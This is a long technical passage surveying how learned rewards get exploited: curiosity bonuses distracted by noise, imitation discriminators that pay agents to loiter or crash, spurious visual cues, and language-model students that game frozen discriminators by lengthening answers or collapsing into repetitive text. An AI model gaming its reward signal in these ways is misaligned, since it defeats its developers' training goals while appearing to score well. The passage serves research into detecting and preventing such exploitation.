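rⁱ = g(o, a) − ε(o′)

where ε(o′) is the logarithm of the current version's mean squared error on the new observation o′. At the television, the old and new versions do equally badly, so the reward averages about zero. Elsewhere, the logarithm makes halving a large error worth as much as halving a small one, about 0.69 in both cases.

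The paper proves that, under its assumptions about the noise and the model, this reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information, and is otherwise at least a constant multiple of the gain. The paper calls the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that. It sets only a minimum reward for a given gain, so a large reward can accompany a small gain.

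One test used pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping reward took about 400 steps and was higher for the random pairs until then. In a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, the new agent visited about 1,340 of them in the version where doing nothing brought up a random photograph, more than any other method tested.

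The same study tested several older repairs in MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill. The researchers divided positions and velocities into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. The noisy version added an extra control, and one of its settings froze the car and gave the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and velocity. The table shows results for five of the seven methods, averaged over five runs.

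| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Pathak's learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The aleatoric mapping agent, which had held up best in Mario, lost more than half its coverage here. Learning-progress monitoring lost the least, but its lead over the ensemble under noise is well within the spread between runs, and without noise the ensemble covered more. The size of the drops is also hard to interpret because the extra control freezes the car, so even an agent that didn't seek out the noise would lose time whenever it happened to use that control. The seven methods don't include an agent without intrinsic reward, which would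 show how much time is lost this way.

### Futures that are hard to identify

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, dropped the prediction of observations altogether. One encoder φ turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for a later state s_f from the same run. Training pulls the two lists together and pushes φ's output away from later states that belong to other starting points. The reward is the distance that remains:

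rⁱ = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

Static that changes at every step doesn't help match a later state to its starting point, so training doesn't push the encoders to represent it. Mohamed and colleagues report that their agent performed equally well in a noisy-television environment with and without the noise.

That result fits the explanation for meaningless static, but an action can have random effects that matter. With perfect encoders, the expected reward is

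−KL(p(s_f|s, a) ‖ p(s_f))

On average, this reward is the negative of the mutual information between the current state and action and a later state, which makes it roughly the opposite of empowerment. It reaches its maximum of zero when the current state and action give no information about where the agent will be later. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to random places in proportion to how often it has visited them before. The agent would get close to the maximum reward every time it used the teleporter, even after it had explored everything. The encoders can't ignore the teleporter's destinations as they ignore static, because the destinations help tell futures apart.

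### Curiosity-Critic

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) returns to subtraction but starts from a broader aim, which is to reward the agent for every improvement in its world model on everything it has seen so far. Testing the model on its whole history at every step would take too much computation, but the improvements on each observation can be added up. Without discounting, each visit contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. For example, if the error is 5 at the visit and later falls to 3 and then 1, the total improvement is (5 − 3) + (3 − 1) = 5 − 1.

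The agent can't know that final error in advance, so a critic φ (a network unrelated to the encoder above) estimates it:

rⁱ = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

Here e is the world model's current error, and φ is the critic's estimate of the final error. Where the surroundings are random, the error can't fall below the irreducible noise, so a correct estimate brings the reward down to about zero. Where they are fully predictable, the final error is zero and the reward equals the current error. Setting φ to zero gives Schmidhuber's original reward, and replacing it with the error after one training step gives the simple improvement reward.

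The critic has to train before the world model's final error is available, so Bhaskara and Wang use the model's error immediately after each update as the critic's target. This error approaches the irreducible noise as the model improves, but early in training it still includes error that the model will later remove.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The other 450 cells show a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the border and moves one cell at a time, while its world model learns to predict the pattern from the cell's row and column. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the learnable cells. The table gives averages over five runs, with the share of the final 5,000 steps that the agent spent in the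 learnable half.

| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Improvement after one update | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, positions | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
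| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, true noise supplied | 1.736 | 95.3% |

The two versions of random network distillation differ only in their input. In one, the predictor receives the agent's row and column, which are the same each time the agent returns to a cell, so the reward fades with repeated visits. In the other, it receives the pixels, which are new at every visit to the random half, so the agent stays there. The version that uses row and column does not get stuck because the designers supplied an input without noise, which an agent with only a camera would not have.

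Curiosity-Critic has the same advantage, because its critic also receives the row and column, so the fairest comparison is with random network distillation on positions. The neural critic's final error was about 16% lower, and its error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation.

Random moves beat four of the other rewards, including the reward for improvement after one update. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the grid has no walls, so a wandering agent easily reaches the learnable half, and that random moves would do much worse in a maze.

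The last column doesn't fully explain the errors. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for visit counts to time wasted on random cells, but the visit-count agent spent more of the final period among learnable cells than the random agent did, and its error was more than twice as large. The agent with the lookup-table critic came close to the neural critic's error with less than half the share of time among learnable cells. The final error must also depend on other things, perhaps which learnable cells the agent visited and in what order.

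### Whether the noise estimate can be exploited

Subtracting a learned estimate of the noise adds a second network, the critic, whose mistakes affect the reward. If the critic underestimates the noise in some cell, the agent receives too much reward there and returns. Bhaskara and Wang argue that this mistake corrects itself, because every return gives the critic another example and raises its estimate until the reward disappears. In their grid, the average estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps and stayed close to it. This supports their argument, but they did not test a frozen critic, which could show whether the continued training was responsible.

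Overestimates of noise are harder to correct. If the critic treats a learnable cell as noisy, the reward there is too low, so the agent stays away and the critic gets few examples that would lower its estimate. Skill discriminators have a similar problem in unfamiliar states. In the grid, the agent moved at random on 30% of its steps, which would have brought it back to some neglected cells. It spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half with the learned critic, compared with 95.3% with the true noise values. This suggests that the critic's errors still misdirected the agent but did not trap it.

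The grid also makes the noise unusually easy to estimate. Once the world model predicts 0.5 for every random pixel, each prediction is off by exactly 0.5, whether the pixel turns out black or white. Every random picture then has the same error, √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, and the critic only has to learn that one number for the whole random half. With photographs, the error would vary from picture to picture. Bhaskara and Wang set negative rewards to zero, so if the error were 6 or 8 with equal probability and the critic correctly estimated the average as 7, the agent would receive a reward of 0 or 1. It would keep receiving 0.5 on average from the noise indefinitely.

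A noise estimate is also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent is supposed to go. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their predicted variances have this problem. In their MiniGrid experiments with λ = 1, an agent was trapped even while subtracting a learned noise estimate. The estimate, the clipping or both could have caused this.

Most of these results come from very small environments, such as a 900-cell grid, a 3D maze with three rooms, and MountainCar, where two numbers describe the car. The video games are larger, but except in Bank Heist, the researchers added most of the noise themselves, using random pixels, unrelated photographs or repeated actions. Bhaskara and Wang ran all their experiments on a laptop, and they propose testing the critic next on Atari, VizDoom and simulated robots.

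## Imitation learners that score well without imitating

An imitation learner earns reward for resembling an expert, whose recorded behaviour replaces the task reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state. Small mistakes then lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where it has had no training and makes larger mistakes, so cloning usually needs many demonstrations.

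Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the learner practise in the environment instead. Their method takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. Here the policy produces behaviour, and a discriminator D learns to tell it from the expert's. Training repeats four steps:

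1. The policy acts in the environment, and the system records each state s and action a.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and the expert's. It learns to output a value D(s, a) near 1 for the expert's actions and near 0 for the learner's.
3. The system converts D into a reward for each of the learner's actions, −ln(1 − D(s, a)), which rises with D.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

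D is the estimated probability that the expert produced the action. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the learner produced it, so the signs in their formulas differ.

Suppose that the discriminator sees as many examples from the expert as from the learner and has learned everything it can from them. Then

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / [ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)]

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the shares of time that the expert and the policy spend on each combination of state and action. If the expert chooses a combination three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75. If the policy matches the expert everywhere, D is 0.5 everywhere. Ho and Ermon prove that the ideal outcome of this contest minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical.

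They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the three-dimensional humanoid task, it matched the expert's performance at every amount of demonstration data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of that performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the method on only one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

### Rewards that pay for time

The proof does not cover tasks in which the agent influences how long an episode lasts. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that the link between such rewards and divergences assumes episodes of equal length. In many tasks the episode ends when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and the agent receives no reward afterwards. The reward −ln(1 − D) is positive for every D between 0 and 1, so every additional step increases the agent's total reward. A common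 alternative, ln D, is always negative, so the agent gets a higher total by stopping than by taking another step.

A third formula, ln D − ln(1 − D), comes from a related method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and can be positive or negative. All three formulas increase with D, so each gives the higher reward to whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's, but their totals over an episode differ. The table gives the undiscounted return for four ways of spending an episode of up to 200 steps.

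| Behaviour | Steps | D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | AIRL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-like success | 20 | 0.5 | 13.9 | −13.9 | 0 |
| Clumsy success | 20 | 0.3 | 7.1 | −24.1 | −16.9 |
| Loitering | 200 | 0.2 | 44.6 | −321.9 | −277.3 |
| Early crash | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −6.9 | −6.6 |

Under −ln(1 − D), loitering earns more than three times as much as expert-like success, although the discriminator correctly gives the loiterer a low probability of being the expert at every step. Loitering would earn less only if its D fell below about 0.07. Under ln D, the crash earns the most of the four, although it has the lowest D. The AIRL formula ranks expert-like success first, but an agent that can only succeed clumsily would still earn more by crashing. The discriminator's probabilities may be exactly right in all these cases. The fault is an objective gap, which arises when the system converts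 the probabilities into rewards and adds up those rewards over episodes of different lengths.

Further training doesn't always correct the fault, even though a co-trained discriminator, unlike a frozen one, can lower its score for loitering as loitering becomes more common. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert walks from the start to the middle and on to the goal. Another policy walks to the middle, goes back to the start, and walks to the middle again before going to the goal.

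A discriminator trained fully on this looping policy gives the backward step a D of 0, because the expert never takes it. The step from start to middle gets 0.5, because it makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping policy's. The last step gets 2/3, because it makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping policy's. The loop therefore earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48, while the direct route earns 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 2.44 and 1.78. The loop earns more even though the discriminator identifies the one wrong step perfectly, because that step carries no penalty and lets the agent repeat a correct one.

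The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm. Kostrikov and colleagues collected 600 demonstrations from people who controlled the arm in virtual reality. In one task the arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. With −ln(1 − D) as the reward, the agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrations.

In tasks where staying upright is the main difficulty, the same bias can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant, so that D was 0.5 for everything the agent did, and trained the agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, without using any demonstrations. Each step gave a reward of 0.69, so the agent learned to delay falling. A good score on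 Hopper is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned anything about the expert from the discriminator.

The formula −ln(1 − D) also magnifies estimation errors, because it rises without limit as D approaches 1. At D = 0.9999 the reward for a single step is 9.2, as much as for 13 steps of perfect imitation. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) warns that an overconfident discriminator can give such scores to poor behaviour early in training, and describes capping the reward as a remedy. In the experiments by Orsini and colleagues, capping brought only small gains with this formula.

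### Rewards after the episode ends

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to the unstated assumption that everything after the end of an episode is worth zero. They replaced the zero with a learned reward. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. An extra input marks this state for the discriminator, and all the other inputs are zero. They added the state to both the expert's and the learner's recordings, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert would have finished by then.

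In the example with 200 steps, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state. The successful agent then earns 0.69 for each of the 180 steps after it finishes, which brings its total to 138.6. The loiterer never finishes, so its total stays at 44.6. The absorbing state is the same after a fall as after a success, so the discriminator has to distinguish the two outcomes by the steps that came before and how early the agent arrives.

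With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The full method also reuses old experience, which cut the number of interactions it needed by a factor of 10 on average.

Orsini and colleagues checked the explanation on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices, including the reward formula. In five of the tasks, better behaviour makes episodes longer. Without absorbing states, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these five. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers added absorbing states, which suggests that much of it came from the bonus for staying alive rather than from imitation.

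With absorbing states added, the AIRL formula did best when the demonstrations came from another trained agent, and ln D was only marginally worse. With human demonstrations, −ln(1 − D) did best. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the agent could not match those demonstrations exactly, since the people chose when to stop but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The AIRL formula corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite if the policy ever visits a state that the expert never visits. −ln(1 − D) corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, so an unavoidable mismatch does less harm. The evidence from human demonstrations covers only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

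### Episode length in later work

Researchers now often avoid the problem by making all episodes equally long. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to invent reward formulas and kept those whose policies came closest to the expert's behaviour. They fixed the episodes of their simulated robots at 1,000 steps. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, they left the length variable because fixing it made performance much worse. Their new formula beat the standard ones in both sets of tasks, but because episode length varies in MinAtar, the sign of a formula's rewards can still help or hurt its performance there.

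Fixing the episode length isn't always an option, as driving simulations show. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) used the AIRL formula to train simulated road users on recordings of real traffic. During training, a car left the simulation when it hit something or drove off the road. The discriminator usually recognised simulated driving, so the average reward was negative, and this often led agents to end their episodes as fast as possible, which a car could do by crashing.

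An earlier model dealt with this by adding 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that the effect of a fixed bonus depends on the discriminator. A more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, which weakens the incentive to avoid a crash. They therefore adjusted the bonus in every round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

When they retrained the earlier model this way on the INTERACTION dataset, its collision rate fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the cars ended up slightly further from where the real ones had gone, with an average error of 9.05 metres instead of 8.51. On a second dataset, the rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 1.09% to 0.67% and the position error barely changed.

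The adjusted bonus uses the bias instead of removing it. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how episodes of equal length compare, but it favours longer episodes over shorter ones. The researchers had to tune the target by hand, and the best value was 33 for one dataset and 9 for the other. Raising it above 9 on the second dataset increased the position error again, because the agents began to put safety ahead of realistic driving.

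The end of an episode can distort training even without a discriminator. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can trigger an emergency stop, and the agent learns from these interventions while a second part of its objective keeps it close to an existing policy. When a stop counted as the end of the episode, the agent learned to put avoiding stops ahead of everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the reward tied to stops was always zero, because a stop also cut off any reward the agent could have earned later. The remedy is to end the recording at the stop but still count the estimated value of the state that follows.

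Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, do without a discriminator altogether. They first clone the expert and then compute the reward from the cloned policy π:

r = α[ln π(a|s) − ln p(a|s)]

Here p is uniform over all actions, and α sets the scale. The reward is positive for the expert's actions in familiar states, negative for wrong actions in those states, and close to zero in unfamiliar states. If the cloned policy is optimal, this reward equals the true one plus bonuses that cancel along any path, so an agent gets no extra reward for going in circles. With this reward, Scherer and colleagues raised a large robot-control model's success rate to at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks.

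### Recognising the expert by the wrong features

Even when episodes are of equal length, a discriminator can recognise the expert by something irrelevant to the task. Suppose that a lamp was on in all the demonstrations and is off when the robot practises. The discriminator can then tell demonstrations from practice by brightness alone. A robot that can reach the switch may exploit the reward by turning on the lamp instead of doing the task. If the switch is out of reach, nothing the robot does changes its score much, so it gets no useful signal and fails at the task without exploiting the reward.

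In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied the problem with two simulated robot arms that lifted, stacked and inserted objects. The agents learned mainly from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. As an agent improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's, so irrelevant details become the easiest way for the discriminator to recognise the expert. Standard adversarial imitation failed on all four main tasks, even without deliberately added misleading cues.

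Żołna and colleagues then introduced such cues in a task where the arm lifts a red block. In one version, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the learner's. In another, they added two blocks irrelevant to the task, and the discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in each of the 100 demonstrations.

The two cues need different fixes. The extra blocks were placed at random for the expert too, so their positions don't indicate who is controlling the arm. The discriminator's mistake in using them is an estimation gap, which more demonstrations would reduce. Żołna and colleagues confirmed the memorisation with 25 demonstrations held out of training. The discriminator's scores for the training demonstrations approached 1, but it classified the held-out ones as the learner's. The gripper colour does separate the expert from the learner, so it creates an objective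 gap. A perfect discriminator would use it, and more demonstrations with the same gripper would only make the discriminator more certain.

Their remedy is to show the discriminator examples that differ only in irrelevant ways and penalise it for telling them apart. They used the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither the expert nor the learner has done much yet. If G measures how well the discriminator separates expert from learner, it trains to maximise

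G(all frames) − G(early frames)

The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. Anything that identifies the expert before the task begins, such as the gripper's colour, therefore stops helping the discriminator, and the designers don't have to list these cues in advance. Frames from a random policy, run in both the expert's setting and the learner's, worked about as well as the early frames.

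They also ended an episode early when the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for 10 steps. This kept successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so success remained a good sign that the data came from the expert. The table compares agents with and without the constraint, all of which used this early stopping. Each score is the number of steps, out of 200, during which the task was solved, taken at the best point in the first 12 hours of training. Some agents trained on randomly distorted images, a standard protection against memorisation.

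| Task | Constraint | Distorted images | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | No | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lifting | Yes | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lifting, extra blocks | No | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting, extra blocks | Yes | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, the constraint raised the score from about 30 to about 180, but only when combined with the distorted images. In a further test, the researchers started the learner's practice episodes with the blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations, so these positions no longer distinguished the learner's episodes from the demonstrations. The unconstrained agent then did much better, which supports the explanation.

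These experiments mainly show agents that lacked a useful reward signal, since the arm could not change how its gripper looked or where the blocks started. Żołna and colleagues simulated the extreme case with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. The learner still had the expert's recordings in its memory, and it reached about half the constrained agent's score on plain lifting but learned almost nothing with the extra blocks.

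The same problem can arise without any irrelevant cue. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) notes that a near-perfect discriminator gives the learner almost the same reward for everything it does. If D is 0.001 for a poor attempt and 0.002 for a better one, the rewards differ by only 0.001, which gives the policy almost no signal about which to repeat.

### A penalty for unstable cues

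In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) describe how a policy could exploit a spurious cue. In their example, a classifier tells cows from camels by the background, and a camera operator's reward depends on the classifier's output. The operator might end up filming scenery with no animal in it. They argue that an imitation learner may similarly drift towards states that score well but involve no meaningful behaviour.

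Their remedy relies on demonstrations from several sources, such as different experts. A cue that reflects the task should work equally well in every source, whereas a spurious one may not. To test this, they multiply the discriminator's output by a number w, which is always 1, and calculate how the loss L would change if w changed slightly. The discriminator then minimises

L + λ(dL/dw)²

with the derivative taken at w = 1 and λ setting the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a dark gripper identifies one expert but not another. A discriminator that relies on darkness is then too cautious on the first expert's data, where a larger w would reduce the loss, and too confident on the second's, where a smaller w would. The penalty discourages both. But if every expert had the same dark gripper, the cue would be equally reliable in all the demonstrations and the penalty would have little to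 work with. The early-frame constraint could still remove it.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann first tested the penalty on a simple navigation task in which each expert detoured through a different intermediate point. They report a consistent benefit, but in their own figures the penalised version beat the unpenalised one in only 16 of 32 comparisons.

The results with simulated walking robots are better. The penalty raised the average score in all 16 comparisons. In one, with a four-legged robot, the score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, while the expert scored 4,304. Scores often varied widely between runs, and in one comparison an older penalty did better. The researchers did not plant a spurious cue in these tasks or measure which features the discriminator used, so the penalty may have helped just by making the discriminator less confident. The experiments did not show any policy behaving like the camera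 operator, and Ovinnikov and Buhmann leave the connection with reward exploitation to future work.

### Differences that the discriminator cannot detect

A policy can also earn a high score without imitating if the discriminator's input lacks the information needed to tell the difference. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies on a teacher's recorded trajectories. In its main experiments, the discriminator receives the robot's joint positions at a single moment, so it can compare how often each pose occurs but not the order of the poses. For example, an arm that closed a door by reversing the teacher's door-opening movement would pass through the same poses equally often. Even a perfect discriminator would give it a D of 0.5, the score of a perfect imitator.

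*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies adversarial imitation to language models and states that the type of discriminator determines which differences the reward can detect. Its discriminator receives eight numbers for each response, including the length, the mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two responses with the same eight numbers earn the same reward, even if one of them is wrong in a way the numbers don't capture. The reward, ln D, is negative, but the model receives it once per response rather than at every word, so it creates no incentive to stop early.

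In the most recent case, *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained agents to play Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time when distinguishing the agent from the expert, which would normally be a sign of good imitation. But the agent played badly. It mostly drifted passively towards the centre, and in games against copies of itself, the pegs fell into the goals more often than those of agents trained by behavioural cloning.

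Sohm and colleagues then took the expert's recordings and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator correctly gave higher scores when the peg was near the ball, but D changed only from 0.50 to 0.52. With a reward of −ln(1 − D), that changes the reward by about 0.04 per step. They suggest that the discriminator may have relied on the size of the actions instead, because the expert never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second, while the learner could command 1.0.

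The learner could have matched that cue by slowing down, and a policy exploiting it would have done so. Instead, the learner commanded the maximum speed on 99.65% of its steps, which suggests a weak signal rather than a reward for a spurious match. The discriminator's low accuracy is also hard to explain if it relied on action size, since speed alone should identify the learner almost every time. Sohm and colleagues stopped training the discriminator whenever it recognised more than 75% of the learner's actions, which may have kept it from learning the cue fully. Limiting the learner to the expert's top speed would help distinguish these explanations.

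## Frozen and retrained discriminators compared

Adversarial imitation retrains its discriminator by design, so its experiments rarely show how much the retraining contributes. Research on learned rewards for robots allows a better comparison because it started with frozen classifiers and added retraining later.

### Classifiers that recognise success

Photographing a finished task, such as a mug on a coaster, is easier than writing a program that recognises one in a camera image. Designers can collect examples of success and failure, train a classifier once to tell them apart, and use the logarithm of its estimated probability of success as the robot's reward.

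The weak point of a frozen classifier is its set of failure examples. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier whose failure examples came from a policy that moved at random. A trained policy can reach states that a random one never does. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the trained policy can learn to seek out states that the classifier mislabels as successes, and that a classifier trained once is safe only if its failure examples cover the entire state space.

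Fu and colleagues instead took the failures from the policy. This is adversarial imitation with examples of the outcome in place of full demonstrations. If the policy finds a state that the classifier overrates, that state joins the failures and its score falls.

In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. It finished 0.64 metres from the goal on average with the retrained classifier and 2.71 metres away with the frozen one. When the objective required it to reach the goal only once, the distances were 0.62 metres with the retrained classifier and 3.93 metres with the frozen one, which was further away than it had started. In an easier maze task the difference was small. The distances alone don't show whether the policy was exploiting the frozen classifier or just getting no useful signal from it.

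Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot arm whose only input was camera images, with 80 example images of success per task. They also tested a version in which the system, at regular intervals, showed a person the image that the classifier had rated highest since the last question and asked whether it was a success. They chose these images because only a state with a high score can be a false success. Each run used 25 to 75 questions. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

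| Reward model | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book onto shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, policy's states as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Retrained on human answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining on the policy's own states was clearly better than freezing, but it failed completely on the mug task, possibly in part because it labels everything the robot does as a failure, including real successes. Singh and colleagues also note that the method usually needs many successes, sometimes several thousand, to keep the classifier from memorising them. In the combined method, a "no" from a person changes nothing, because the state already counts as a failure. The advantage over retraining on the policy's states alone must therefore have come from the new successes that people confirmed.

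### Distilling GPT-5-Chat

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, reports a more direct comparison. Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher here was GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that provides only its text, so the student could not learn from the teacher's internal probabilities.

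In their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation, a discriminator reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score D, which here can be any number. For each prompt it trains on the teacher's answer y_T and the student's answer y_S by minimising

−ln σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers score the same and 0.13 if the teacher's scores 2 points higher. The student's reward is D(y_S).

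The students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and trained for three passes over this data, about 2,400 steps in total. In the first pass, the student trained directly on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The other two passes were adversarial.

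For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues gave the student the same first pass, then held the student fixed while the discriminator trained on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit it, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With the co-trained discriminator, they saw no sign of exploitation over what they describe as thousands of steps.

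The frozen discriminator had probably seen few answers anywhere near that long, so its high scores for them look like an estimation gap. But freezing would be a problem even if the discriminator had been perfect when training began. With the pairwise loss, the ideal score of an answer is ln(p_T/p_S) plus a constant, where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student produce it. For example, if the teacher uses a numbered list in 60% of its answers and the student in 30%, lists score ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 and plain prose scores ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56. If these scores stay frozen, the student maximizes its reward by always writing lists. If the discriminator is retrained when the student uses lists in 90% of its answers, lists score −0.41 and prose scores 1.39, which pushes the student back toward prose. The two scores are equal only when the student uses lists 60% of the time,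 as the teacher does.

### How much the comparison shows

The result comes from one comparison, and the two discriminators differed in their training before the student began to optimise against them, as well as in whether they were frozen. Two passes over 200,000 prompts in batches of 256 take about 1,560 steps, so "thousands" of adversarial steps is an overstatement, but this is still about five times as long as the frozen discriminator lasted.

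The sign of exploitation in this comparison was answer length, so a student that learned to sound authoritative while getting facts wrong would have gone unnoticed if its answers were of normal length. Training would also look just as stable if the student and the discriminator shared a blind spot, which Wang and colleagues warn can happen. A severe hidden exploit is less likely, however, given that human judges preferred the co-trained students' answers in more than half of the cases, and the alternative in fewer than 30%, in almost every comparison with the original or conventionally distilled models.

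The final scores can't rule out exploitation through length, because Chi and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report partly by length. Among the versions whose answers had an acceptable length, they chose the one that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored highest. Even after this selection, all five co-trained students wrote longer answers than the teacher on the main test set, averaging 372 to 439 tokens. Students trained only on the teacher's text averaged 318 to 329. An optimal discriminator would have penalized this difference, so retraining evidently left some of the drift uncorrected. The extra length may also have raised the co-trained students' scores, since the instructions to GPT-4o listed "level of detail" among the qualities to rate.

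*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter model. After training on 4,000 expert answers, the model beat its original version in 79.0% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Further training against a frozen discriminator lengthened its answers from 574 to 1,480 tokens and reduced the win rate to 58.1%. Training instead against a discriminator that was refitted to recent answers raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%. This discriminator's inputs include length, so refitting could correct the length exploit directly.

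### A frozen teacher as the reward

In another common form of distillation, the teacher's own probabilities serve as the reward and the teacher stays fixed. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat this as reinforcement learning in which each token receives

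A = ln π_T − ln π_S

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token.

In the first of two pairs of small models compared on competition mathematics, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-4B, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had received no instruction training. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its answers reached the length limit of 8,192 tokens and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher reached the limit in 2.1% of its answers, and none were severely repetitive. The second pair's training curves converged as smoothly as those of the successful first pair.

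The problem was visible before training started. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by their average value of A. In the successful pair, the highest-ranked answers were more often correct. In the other pair, they were almost never correct, and they were longer and more repetitive than the rest. One consisted almost entirely of "T 10" repeated over 2,000 times.

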